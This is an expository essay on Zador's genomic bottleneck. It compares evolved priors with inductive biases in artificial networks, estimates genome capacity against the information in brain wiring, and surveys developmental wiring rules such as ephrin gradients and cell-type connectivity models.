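# The genomic bottleneck: evolved priors, learned inductive biases in AI, and whether they converge

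## Priors, inductive bias and standards of similarity

The genomic bottleneck is the gap between what a genome can store and what an explicit list of a brain's connections would need. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador introduced the idea in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) while trying to explain why young animals need so little practice. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from the start. Zador argued that most animal behaviour must therefore be encoded in the genome, which has room only for rules that generate a wiring diagram, not for the diagram itself. On this view, evolution builds in tendencies to learn some things more readily than others. Engineers also build such tendencies into artificial neural networks, either by hand or by using a slow learning process to shape a fast one. Many researchers now describe evolution and machine learning in the same terms,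 which raises the possibility that brains and machines develop similar concepts.

### Why data never fix a generalisation alone

Take the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and find the next number. Nearly everyone answers 10. Zador uses this puzzle to show that the four numbers do not force that answer. Suppose the rule behind the sequence may be any polynomial of degree 4, a formula that adds up multiples of x, x², x³ and x⁴ and a constant, where x is the position in the sequence. The formula has five adjustable coefficients, and it takes five points to pin down five coefficients. The sequence supplies four. Every polynomial up to degree 4 that fits it has the form

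f(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

The long product is zero at positions 1 to 4, so the formula gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for any value of c. At position 5 the product is 24 and the formula gives 10 + 24c, which is 10 if c is 0 and 42 if c is 4/3. The four known terms fit both rules, so they can't be used to choose between them.

If the fifth term turned out to be 10, that would rule out the 42 curve. But the sixth term could still be anything, because a polynomial of degree 5 can fit all five terms and still have a free coefficient.

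To arrive at 10, a solver needs an assumption that the sequence does not supply. Zador suggests discouraging the higher powers of x, so that the solver chooses a straight line whenever one fits. This is an example of an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. The bias can be absolute, so that the learner considers only lines, or a matter of degree, so that curves carry a penalty that enough evidence can outweigh. A learner with an absolute bias towards lines will never discover that a sequence was cubic. No learner can avoid having some such preference, and for any given preference there are data on which it does badly (the no-free-lunch theorems make this precise).

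A prior is an inductive bias present before the learning in question starts. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in, and its prior is the starting distribution over hypotheses. The observations still can't settle the puzzle, because the line and the 42 curve both predict the four observed terms with certainty. Updating on them multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the learner's odds between the line and the curve don't change.

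Many writers use "prior" and "inductive bias" interchangeably, as does *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021). The difference is one of timing. A schoolgirl on her fiftieth number puzzle expects the answer to be 10 partly because of the previous forty-nine. Her expectation is a prior for this puzzle, but over her whole childhood it is a product of learning. Similarly, anything an animal inherits is a prior for that animal but a result of its lineage's evolution.

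### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from another unit by that connection's weight, adds up the products, and passes on a number that depends on whether the sum clears a threshold. For a network in which each of N units feeds every other, Zador counts N thresholds and N² weights, so a thousand units have about a million weights. The network's architecture is the number of units, how they are arranged in layers, and which of them connect.

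Engineers seldom set the weights by hand. In supervised learning, the most common textbook case, they collect training data, which are pairs of an input and its right answer, such as a photograph and the word "giraffe". They start the weights at small random values, a step called random initialisation, because units with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The computer then runs an input through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this correction over the training data, often millions of times, is called gradient descent. Afterwards the engineers try the network on test data, which they kept out of training. A network that does well on the training data but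 badly on the test data has overfitted.

According to Zador, a network with enough weights can fit any function, but a more flexible network generally needs more examples to avoid overfitting. One system for answering questions about images used more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, for a year to get that many. In practice, size and overfitting are less closely linked than this trade-off implies, since networks with more weights than training examples often generalise well.

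A large network has a vast number of weight settings that fit its training data perfectly. Which one training reaches depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the path gradient descent takes. All of these are sources of inductive bias, even when nobody intended them to be. Convolutional networks are the standard example of a deliberate bias. Each unit responds to a small patch of an image, and units looking at different patches share the same weights, so whatever the network learns about an edge in one corner applies everywhere else in the image. The engineers who built these networks took some inspiration from the visual cortex.

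### Neurons, genomes and two kinds of loop

The units in a brain are neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically at connections called synapses. Synapses differ in strength, roughly as weights do. A nervous system's connectome is the full set of connections between its neurons.

An animal's connectome grows during development, when a fertilised egg divides into many cells that take on different types, move into place and send out fibres towards one another. The genome, an organism's complete DNA sequence, guides this process. By Zador's count, the human genome is at least a million times too small to list every connection in the brain. It can instead hold wiring rules, such as "cells with label A connect to cells with label B", each of which fixes many connections at once. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what brain research might offer to AI safety, treats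 development as the step that decompresses such rules into a wiring diagram.

Neuroscientists and engineers use the word "learning" differently, which causes confusion. For a neuroscientist, learning is a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, so it happens within one lifetime. Engineers use the word for any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in a network's parameters. Zador points out that evolution also extracts regularities from the world, over a much longer time, and that training an artificial network has to accomplish what evolution and learning within a lifetime do together. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

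He pictures the animal case as two nested loops. The inner loop is learning within one lifetime, and the outer loop is evolution, which is slower and sets what the learning starts from. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* describes the outer loop as optimisation, with genes as the adjustable parameters and fitness as the objective, though it admits that this description is loose. Machine learning can also be described as two loops, with training for a single task as the inner loop and a slower search over designs or starting weights as the outer one.

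Two of Zador's examples show different things that "innate" can mean. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species foster pups of the other, the pups grow up to dig like their biological parents, so the difference does not come from upbringing. The other example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that becomes active when an animal is at a particular spot. Rat pups have a working map of space the first time they explore an open area outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate, but the assignment of cells to spots is not, and it changes whenever the rat enters a new environment. Burrowing is close to a finished skill, while the tendency to form a map is a prior in the full sense, because it shapes what the animal will learn and leaves the content open.

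### Quine's innate standard

In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) approached the sequence problem through ordinary objects. He began with the question "What tends to confirm an induction?", where induction means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. One of the puzzles that prompted the question is Nelson Goodman's. Call an object "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

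The other puzzle, Carl Hempel's, is that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, as an instance of the second statement, ought to support the first. Hardly anyone thinks it does. Quine's explanation for both puzzles was that only some groupings support generalisation, and that "grue things" and "non-black things" are not among them. People can tell the difference because they have what he called an "innate flair" for natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect the world and not merely the interests of whoever does the grouping.

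The flair consists of a sense of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that an animal with no such ordering before its first lesson could never form a habit, since everything would be equally similar to everything else. A similarity standard is a learner's ordering of which things resemble which, and so it determines how far a lesson about one thing carries over to another. It is an inductive bias described in terms of objects instead of formulas. For a learner that finds green emeralds more alike than grue ones, "all emeralds are green" is the natural generalisation.

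Quine appealed to Darwin to explain why an inborn sense of similarity should be any guide to nature. In the passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls this sense "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection" insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. Creatures whose inductions keep failing tend to die out. He held this view for the rest of his life. In late writings discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he credits natural selection with similarity standards that suit the course of natural events and are "largely fixed in the genes".

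Natural selection favours traits that increase reproduction, whether or not they lead to true beliefs, so evolved judgements may be unreliable. An animal that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong about predators, but it may still leave more young than one that waits to be sure. The survey page *Evolutionary Epistemology* sorts philosophers into optimists such as Quine and pessimists who worry about adaptive error of this kind. According to Vlerick and Broadbent (2015), a growing number of naturalists (philosophers who study knowledge as part of natural science) side with the optimists and hold that ways of thinking that aid survival are mostly reliable. Quine's optimism was limited, though. He thought selection had given people a sensitivity to colour that helps them with food but misleads them about deeper regularities, and that science had to develop better standards of similarity to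 get past it.

Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, distinguish groupings that are natural because of how the world is from groupings that are natural because of how some mind works. An inductive bias guarantees only that a grouping is natural for the mind that has the bias. Selection is supposed to make the two kinds of naturalness match, and how closely it does so is an empirical question.

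The claim that the standard is literally in the genes is also open to doubt. *Evolution Quotes* argues, in a discussion of the passage with commenters, that people inherit dispositions to form similarity standards, not the standards themselves. If that is right, what the genome contains is a separate question from what the adult treats as similar, because development and experience come in between.

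A machine has no ancestors in Quine's sense, so his explanation does not carry over directly. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), filed under the initials of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, offers an early response. It suggests that AI should evade Quine's problem instead of solving it, by restricting the language in which a robot can frame its hypotheses. A robot with no word for "grue" will never project it. This works, but the robot's standard of similarity is then the programmer's, passed on through the choice of vocabulary.

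A trained network's similarity standard is less clear, because nobody writes its vocabulary. Training it on one more labelled photograph of a cat changes its weights, which changes its answers on other photographs, some a lot and some hardly at all. That pattern of changes is its similarity standard, and it has the same operational meaning as the animal's response to the pink ellipse. The standard could come from the architecture, the starting weights, the training data or some outer loop that shaped all of these.

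### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for treating evolution and machine learning as versions of one process runs as follows.

1. A genome is far too small to list the connections of a large brain.
2. It therefore stores rules that generate the connections.
3. Natural selection acts on those rules.
4. Evolution therefore selects inductive biases for the learning that takes place within a lifetime.
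5. Outer loops in machine learning do the same for artificial networks.
6. Learners that such processes shape in one world should therefore come to share abstractions, summaries that drop most detail and keep what is useful for predicting or acting.

Zador argues for the first four and recommends something like the fifth. More recent work often starts from the claim about evolution. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) says that genetically assembled circuits give at least some species abilities before any learning, and that these circuits have strong inductive biases for rapid learning. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes evolution as distilling inductive biases into a compressed genome, and names meta-learning (training over many tasks so that new ones are learned faster) as a way to give artificial networks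 similar structural priors.

Each of these steps can fail on its own. A genome too small to list the brain's connections might still leave most of them to chance and experience rather than specify them by rules. Selection acts on the reproductive success of whole animals, so a wiring rule can spread because it reduces the resources needed to grow a brain, regardless of its effect on learning. And a rule can improve innate performance, meaning how well an animal does a task before any learning on it, without affecting how the animal generalises from experience. The deer mouse's burrow may be an example.

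An early claim in the list can also fail without undermining the later ones. A species with a genome large enough to specify every synapse could still evolve inductive biases, because animals that learned the right things quickly would still leave more young. The genome's small size matters more to Zador's further claim that limiting how much information can be inherited favours generic rules, which are more likely to generalise well.

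The same claim complicates the comparison with machines. Zador notes that when engineers reuse a trained network for a new task, they usually copy all or a large fraction of its weights, whereas an animal passes far less on to its offspring. Copying all the weights might well supply useful priors, but not because of a bottleneck.

The claim about shared abstractions is the most ambitious of the six, and Zador does not make it. He comes closest when he says that "general" intelligence means a set of human abilities so specific that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match them. That argument is about machines built to do what people do. Two learners in the same meadow, such as a frog and a bee, may need such different things from it that selection gives them different abstractions.

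Quine believed in a convergence of sorts. Two people who look at a rabbit from different angles both say "rabbit", even though their nerve endings do not correspond. He explained this agreement by a "preestablished harmony" between their similarity standards, which natural selection had produced. But the two people share a species' genes as well as a world, so we cannot tell from their agreement which is responsible. Testing whether a shared world is enough would take learners that do not share the same species' genes, such as animals from distant lineages or artificial networks.

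## How much the genome can store and how much a brain's wiring would need

A genome is a sequence written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Picking one letter out of four takes two yes-or-no answers, or 2 bits, so a genome n letters long can store at most 2n bits. Geneticists count in base pairs because DNA has two strands, but each letter determines its partner, so the second strand adds no information. A genome could list a brain's connections only if the list fit within 2n bits.

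### A worm and a human

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 10⁸ base pairs, so its genome can store about 2 × 10⁸ bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) compared this with a table that uses one bit to record whether each of the worm's 302 neurons connects to each of the others. The table has 302 × 302 entries, or about 9 × 10⁴ bits, which is less than a two-thousandth of the genome's capacity. Using 8 bits per entry to record the strength of each connection as well would still take less than half a percent.

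The worm's genome has more than enough room for a list of its neural connections, but that doesn't prove the worm uses one. Worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring, which could come from either such a list or reliable wiring rules.

The human genome has 3.1 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, which gives 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Each person inherits two copies, but they are so nearly identical that the second adds little information. For the brain, Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. Because nearly all pairs of neurons are unconnected, listing the neuron at the other end of each synapse takes less space than a full table of every possible connection. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so the list takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome, somewhat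 less than the factor of a million that Zador gives.

### How the answer moves

Zador's count leaves out the strengths of the synapses. Adding four bits for each strength would lengthen the list by about a tenth, and he suspects that noise in synapses keeps the brain from setting their strengths very precisely. A larger correction shortens the list, because the order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't matter. Ignoring the order saves about 8.5 bits per synapse, which leaves 28.

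Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which has about 10¹⁰ neurons. A full table of its connections would take 10²⁰ bits. Their sparse version needs about N log N bits for N synapses, which they estimate at 260 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A neuron also can't reach every other neuron, so an address could be much shorter than 37 bits. Suppose, very generously, that growth narrowed each synapse to two candidate partners and the genome only had to specify which one. The list would then need 1 bit per synapse, or 10¹⁴ bits, and the genome would still be 16,000 times too small.

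The genome's side of the comparison is less certain, since much of the genome may do nothing. If changing a DNA letter has no effect on the animal, natural selection can't preserve that letter, and mutations eventually scramble the sequence around it. So only the letters that selection maintains count toward the instructions an animal inherits.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for functional DNA by aligning the genomes of pairs of mammals and measuring the distances between insertions and deletions. In DNA that does nothing, these changes accumulate freely and the distances follow a predictable pattern. The distances are longer in functional DNA, because animals with harmful insertions or deletions there leave fewer descendants. Closely related species share more functional DNA than distant ones, since DNA gains and loses functions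 over time. By extrapolating to the present, they estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is functional, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%, or 220 to 286 million letters. At 2 bits a letter, 8.2% is about 64 megabytes.

The much higher figure of 80% comes from ENCODE, a project to map biochemical activity across the genome. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if any of its tests detected activity there, such as transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, point out that 80% is hard to reconcile with the half to two-thirds of the genome that consists of inactivated transposable elements, sequences that once spread by inserting themselves at new places in the DNA. They give a range of 3% to 15% from evolutionary comparisons, and more recent estimates fall within it. *Leveraging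 Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023), which draws on 240 species, estimates that about 13% of the genome is under some degree of constraint. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025) infers that mutations would be harmful at 9.0% to 9.2% of the letters outside protein-coding genes.

The dispute over biochemical activity continues. *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* (2026) tested whether chance could explain why cells transcribe at least 75% of the genome. According to Cai (2026), in *"Dark" or "Junk"?*, the study used a deep-learning model to predict how much transcription would start in reversed and shuffled human DNA. Transcription above the predicted level is some evidence that part of the RNA has a use, but it doesn't show that the exact DNA letters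 matter. Only letters that matter can hold a wiring instruction.

The table shows how many times longer than the genome each list would be.

| What the list records | Bits | Against the whole genome | Against 8.2% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible connection in the cortex, yes or no | 10²⁰ | 16 billion times | 200 billion times |
| Zador: an address for each synapse in the brain | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 600,000 times | 7 million times |
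| Shuvaev and colleagues: the sparse cortex | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 340,000 times | 4 million times |
| One bit for each synapse in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 16,000 times | 200,000 times |

Even the most lenient combination leaves the genome short by a factor of 16,000, and using ENCODE's estimate that 80% of the genome is functional would only raise that to 20,000. All of these figures also assume that the genome specifies only the brain's wiring, although it must specify the rest of the body too.

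The lungfish genome is about 60 times as large as the human genome, by Galeota-Sprung and colleagues' figure. A human genome that size would still be 10,000 times too small to hold Zador's list. Genome size is also a poor guide to useful content, since it bears little relation to how complex an organism appears.

Some biologists think that harmful mutations limit how much of the genome can be functional. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) reports 70 to 150 new mutations per person and estimates that people can sustain 2.1 to 10 harmful ones per generation, which would limit the functional share to about 10%. A related argument compares the average person with an imaginary one who has no harmful mutations. If a quarter of the genome were functional, that person would be about 3,000 times as fit as average, which sounds absurd. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues reject this argument because nobody without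 harmful mutations would ever be born. In their model, where a mutation carried in both copies reduces fitness by 1%, the fittest person likely to exist among a billion would be only 2.7 times as fit as average. If they are right, mutation alone doesn't explain why the functional part of the genome is so small.

### What the count rules out

Suppose that everything outside the genome is fixed, including the egg cell and the surroundings, and that chance plays no part in development. Each genome then produces exactly one brain, so there can't be more possible brains than possible genomes. A genome of human length, at 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, can take 2 to the power of 6.2 × 10⁹ forms. At 28 bits per synapse, there are about 2 to the power of 2.8 × 10¹⁵ possible wiring diagrams. Genomes of that length could therefore produce only a vanishingly small fraction of the diagrams.

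This means a genome can't work as a look-up table for arbitrary wiring. But evolution only had to find some wiring diagrams that work, and those could all lie within the tiny fraction that short genomes can produce.

Whether they do depends on how far a wiring diagram can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x and then stops. K(x) can be tiny even when x is very large. For example, if each neuron in a grid of a billion connects to its four nearest neighbours, an explicit list of addresses would need about 120 billion bits, but a program of a few lines could print it. For a grid a thousand times larger, only one number in the program would change. Zador uses a version of this example, as do Shuvaev and colleagues.

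The output can also look complex. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. With five internal states and two symbols, the table has ten entries and takes less than 50 bits. One such machine, started on a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can simply read it off a connectome. Finding a short program that generates the connectome puts an upper limit on its complexity, but failing to find one proves very little. Gregory Chaitin, one of the theory's founders, admits in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (2018) that the measure "looked unapproachable for real-world applications". He still published a book in 2012 that treats evolution as a random walk through possible programs, but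 he had no way to test the idea.

Shuvaev and colleagues raise a fair objection to examples like the grid. Simple developmental rules are good at repeating a module, which may largely explain the retina, but a repeated module can't encode something as specialised as a spider's ability to build a web. Short programs therefore have to produce structures that are irregular and useful as well as large. Shuvaev and colleagues try to show this with experiments in which a small network generates the weights of a larger one.

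### Where the other bits could come from

The wiring of an adult brain can't contain more information than went into making it. Roughly,

K(W) ≤ G + M + E + R

where W is the wiring, G the information in the genome, M a description of the cell machinery and physical laws that turn a genome into an animal, E what the surroundings supply, including everything the animal learns, and R the outcomes of chance events during growth. If K(W) is smaller than G, nothing is missing and the bottleneck is just compression. If it is larger, the difference comes from the other three terms, and the count gives no hint of their shares.

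Learning need not account for the whole difference between what the genome can store and what a brain's wiring would need. Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, credit it all to learning when they predict that animals with tighter genomic constraints will stay more adaptable after birth, since "learning must compensate for what cannot be pre-specified". Zador starts from much the same arithmetic but concludes that most animal behaviour is innate.

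Much of the information in a brain's wiring could come from chance. Shuvaev and colleagues mention a rule of the form "let each neuron connect on average to 10% of nearby neighbors". If each neuron has 10,000 neighbours, this rule gives it an average of 1,000 synapses, the number in Zador's count. Recording whether a connection with a 10% chance formed takes 0.47 bits on average, so one neuron's connections take about 4,700 bits and those of 10¹¹ neurons take 4.7 × 10¹⁴. That is some 75,000 times the capacity of the genome, even though the rule fits in one sentence and the brain has learned nothing.

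The animal may not need any of those bits. If any random 10% of neighbours would serve equally well, the list contains a lot of detail that no behaviour depends on. How much of a real connectome is like this is an empirical question, and the answer affects the argument more than whether each synapse takes 28 or 37 bits.

### The environment as a library

A genome can also specify a brain partly through learning. One response to the bottleneck is to compare evolution to a programmer who uses libraries of existing code, where one line can run thousands of others, with the whole environment as the library. Because the world is far more complex than any brain, genes only have to turn information already in the environment into a brain, rather than describe one from scratch.

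A result due to Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin makes this more precise. Up to a small correction,

K(W | E) ≈ K(W) − I(W : E)

where K(W | E) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the wiring when it can consult the environment for free, and I(W : E) is the information that the wiring and the environment share. The more a brain's structure reflects the world, the less the genome has to supply. For wiring that reflects nothing outside, like a random string, the library is no help.

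Suppose parents reliably show their children pictures of bears. Every child then acquires the concept of a bear, though fully describing a bear would take far more bits than the genes that lead parents to show the pictures and children to look at them. People would normally say the children learned the concept, but on the library view it is equally fair to say that the genes encode it in compressed form, because the children could hardly have ended up with anything else.

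One objection to the library view is that it just renames priors: the genome gives a head start on depth perception and a tendency to attend to faces, and experience supplies the content. Defenders answer that genes could also operate on the results of learning, for example by copying a learned circuit into another region or joining half of it to a different circuit. If so, a short instruction could build something elaborate out of parts that experience had already made. This is a conjecture, and they offer no example of it from any animal.

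The comments on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* raise one reason it is hard to separate the environment's contribution from the genome's. The environment may determine part of how a butterfly's body grows, but if the relevant surroundings are almost the same for every butterfly, comparing individuals won't reveal it. The test is to change the surroundings. Fostering did this for deer mice and showed that their burrows don't depend on the mother's example. A child raised without bears, or pictures or stories of them, would presumably have no concept of bears.

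The library also takes time to use. A language model converses poorly until it has been trained on an enormous amount of text, however well its designers choose its starting weights, and sceptics of the library view expect the same of a brain that nobody has taught. Children have years to learn from the world, but a colt walks within hours of birth, having had little to learn from except the womb. The library view therefore helps least with the innate abilities that Zador wanted to explain.

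## How genes specify wiring rules, and whether they can specify concepts

Genes have to direct the growth of a colt's brain without listing its connections, and they do it mostly through proteins. Some proteins switch other genes on or off. Others sit on a cell's surface, where neighbouring cells can bind to them. Still others are released into the surrounding tissue and affect cells farther away.

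### Labels, gradients and routes

Nearly every cell in an animal has the same genome, but different cells use different genes. When a cell divides, its two daughters can receive different regulatory proteins, or different signals from their neighbours, and so switch on different genes. Many rounds of this produce the brain's cell types. Biologists now define types in the cortex by grouping cells with similar gene activity. The groups agree broadly with older classifications by shape and connections, according to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*.

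Roger Sperry found the classic evidence that cells also carry labels for wiring. In the 1940s he cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back and the animals could see again, but a frog would lunge downwards at a fly above its head, and it never learned to correct this. The nerve fibres had returned to their old targets in the tectum, the part of the brain that receives them, even though rotating the eyes had made those targets wrong. Sperry concluded that fibres and targets carry matching chemical labels, an idea known as chemoaffinity.

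A human eye has about a million output cells, so giving each one its own label would take about a million labels. Sperry later suggested that a few chemicals could mark positions by their concentration, much as latitude and longitude do. In the 1990s biologists identified molecules that fit this description, the ephrins and their receptors. Fibres from the side of the retina nearest the temple carry many of these receptors. Ephrins, which are most concentrated at the back of the tectum, repel these fibres, so they stop near the front. Fibres from the nasal side carry fewer receptors and grow further back. A second set of molecules orders the other axis. The same rule works for a thousand cells or a million because it doesn't refer to individual cells.

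But the labels don't fix exactly where each fibre connects. When researchers removed half of a goldfish's tectum, the regrowing fibres eventually squeezed the whole map into the remaining half. Fibres evidently compete for space as well as following labels.

Nerve fibres also have to reach the right part of the brain. The growing tip of a fibre turns towards some molecules and away from others. In the spinal cord, for example, a protein called netrin attracts certain fibres to the midline. Once across, they become sensitive to another protein, Slit, which repels them and keeps them from crossing back. A long route can therefore consist of short legs, each with its own local cues. The same cue can attract one fibre and repel another that carries different receptors.

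### Repeated circuits and activity before birth

A few wiring rules recur throughout the cortex. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, connect strongly to others of their own type. Among inhibitory neurons, Pvalb cells connect to the cell bodies of nearby pyramidal cells, Sst cells connect to the outer ends of pyramidal cells' input branches, and VIP cells connect mainly to other inhibitory cells. Fibres pass close to many cells without forming synapses on them, so proximity alone doesn't predict the wiring. Cell type predicts it better, because different types make different synaptic molecules.

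The number of such rules the cortex needs is less clear. The Sst class has subtypes with their own preferred partners. Pyramidal cells of a single type in one area of mouse cortex also divide into groups that project to different sets of areas. Each such division adds rules, though far fewer than one per synapse.

Zador points out that the visual and auditory areas have similar wiring, which suggests that one circuit can serve several senses, with the input determining much of what it does. Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the auditory pathway, and the auditory cortex developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The cells' arrangement was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, so the area's origin still affected its organisation.

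The nervous system generates some of the activity that shapes its circuits. Before a mouse's eyes open, waves of spontaneous firing sweep across its retinas. Neighbouring cells fire together, and synapses tend to strengthen when the cells on both sides are active together. This sharpens the rough map that the gradients laid down. In mutant mice with abnormal waves, the map still forms but stays blurred.

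The waves can also prepare an animal for particular features of the world. Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues reported in 2021 that, for a short period in newborn mice, the waves travel in the same direction that a scene moves across the eye when the animal walks forward. When they disrupted this direction, cells in the midbrain developed abnormal responses to motion. This activity looks like learning, but its information comes from the genome, since the mouse has not yet seen anything.

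### Wiring rules as equations

The physicist Albert-László Barabási and the neuroscientist Dániel Barabási proposed a model in 2020 that generates a connectome from the genes each neuron uses. With W for the wiring, as before, it is

W = X O Xᵀ

X has a row for each neuron and a column for each gene, with a 1 wherever the neuron uses the gene. O is a small table of rules, with a 1 in row p and column q if a neuron using gene p forms synapses onto neurons using gene q. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. For one pair of neurons, i and j, the equation says

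W_ij = Σ X_ip O_pq X_jq

where the sum runs over all pairs of genes p and q. Neuron i connects to neuron j if at least one rule matches the genes of both.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 use gene A, neurons 3, 4 and 5 use gene B, and O contains the single rule "A connects to B". The equation turns that one entry in O into a block of six connections in W, from each of the first two neurons to each of the other three. With 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, W has a million entries and O has only 100.

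X still has 10,000 entries, so the saving is real only if a short process can generate the labels. Cell division could do this. If the two daughter cells differ in a different gene at each round, ten rounds produce 1,024 cells with 1,024 different combinations. In the same way, 37 genes would be enough to give every neuron in a human brain its own combination, and O would have 1,369 entries. A table that small could produce only a tiny fraction of the possible wiring diagrams, as is true of any short genome.

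The model predicts that connectomes contain many blocks in which every neuron in one group connects to every neuron in another. The Barabásis found more large blocks like this than chance would produce in the connectomes of three species, and in many of these blocks the neurons shared patterns of gene use. This is suggestive evidence for the model, but neighboring neurons often use similar genes and connect to the same partners, so position might explain part of the result.

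A stricter test is to solve the equation for O, the wiring rules. István Kovács and the Barabásis did this for *C. elegans*, using the worm's electrical connections and the activity of the genes for innexins, the proteins that form those connections. They also accounted for the fact that neurons can connect only if they touch. They obtained 19 rules, of which earlier experiments already supported five and the other 14 are predictions.

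The Barabásis' rules always give the same wiring from the same genes. Zador's laboratory has studied a version in which chance plays a part. In Lachi, Huang and colleagues' *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, the genome stores only an average strength and a spread for each pair of cell types, and each connection is a random draw:

W_ij ~ Normal(μ_st, σ²_st)

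Here neuron i is of type s, neuron j is of type t, and μ_st and σ_st are the average and spread for that pair of types. With only one type, this is ordinary random initialisation. With as many types as neurons, every connection has its own distribution and the genome saves no space. The interesting cases have an intermediate number of types.

The team used gradient descent to adjust the averages and spreads, then tested newly sampled networks without further training. The tasks included recognising handwritten digits and small photographs. The random model did better than a model without randomness when the genome was much smaller than the network, but worse when it was only slightly smaller. In controlling a simulated four-legged "ant", the random model reached about 75% of an ordinary network's reward even with no compression. That share fell gradually as the number of types decreased,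 then sharply at around 16 types.

Lachi and colleagues also found that networks drawn from one genome did better on average than a single network with every connection set to its average strength. One likely reason is that, without random differences, all the neurons of a type have identical connections and compute the same thing, so most of the network's units are redundant. When the team drew 100 networks and tested them on ants with normal and lengthened legs, performance varied widely. A lineage whose offspring vary this much is more likely to have some that suit a changed environment. These simulations show that random wiring can be useful under tight compression, but they don't show that brains evolved to exploit it.

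### The genome as a generative model

A table like O makes the genome look like a list of instructions, but Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue in *The Genomic Code* that this is misleading. They also reject the comparison to a blueprint. The parts of a blueprint correspond to the parts of a building, whereas most stretches of DNA correspond to no particular part of the body. A blueprint also doesn't explain how to build the thing, or allow for the variation that appears even among genetically identical animals in the same conditions. A computer program does describe a process, but the word "program" suggests explicit steps, and no one can read the steps of development off the DNA in order.

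Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney compare the genome to the middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The middle layer is narrow, so an autoencoder trained on pictures of horses has to capture what horses have in common. Engineers can then feed new values into that layer to get pictures of new horses. These values are called latent variables, and usually none of them stands for a recognisable feature such as a tail. On this view, evolution does the compressing, DNA holds the latent variables, and development does the reconstructing. DNA directly encodes only how strongly molecules bind to one another, and the animal's form results from many such affinities acting together.

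The comparison explains why one trait usually depends on many genes and one gene usually affects many traits. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge that it has gaps. An embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, and each new kind of cell makes different parts of the genome accessible. They also leave open how evolution assigns credit to particular changes. Training an autoencoder involves comparing each output with the original picture, but natural selection has no original and only favours animals that leave more offspring.

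### What develops without experience

Researchers test whether an ability depends on an experience by removing that experience, as fostering did for the burrowing mice. Hopi Hoekstra's group then crossed the oldfield mouse, which digs a long burrow with an escape tunnel, with a species of deer mouse that digs a simpler burrow. They found that three regions of the genome affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and a different region affected whether the mouse dug an escape tunnel.

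Blocking nerve impulses is a more drastic test. Dániel Barabási, Gregor Schuhknecht and Florian Engert raised zebrafish in a drug that stops neurons from firing, which prevented both visual learning and spontaneous waves. After the researchers washed the drug out, the fish swam and mostly turned the right way to follow a moving pattern. Chemical labels and gradients can therefore build at least one working visual circuit without nerve impulses, at least in zebrafish. The mutant mice's blurred maps show that mammals rely on activity for some of the precision.

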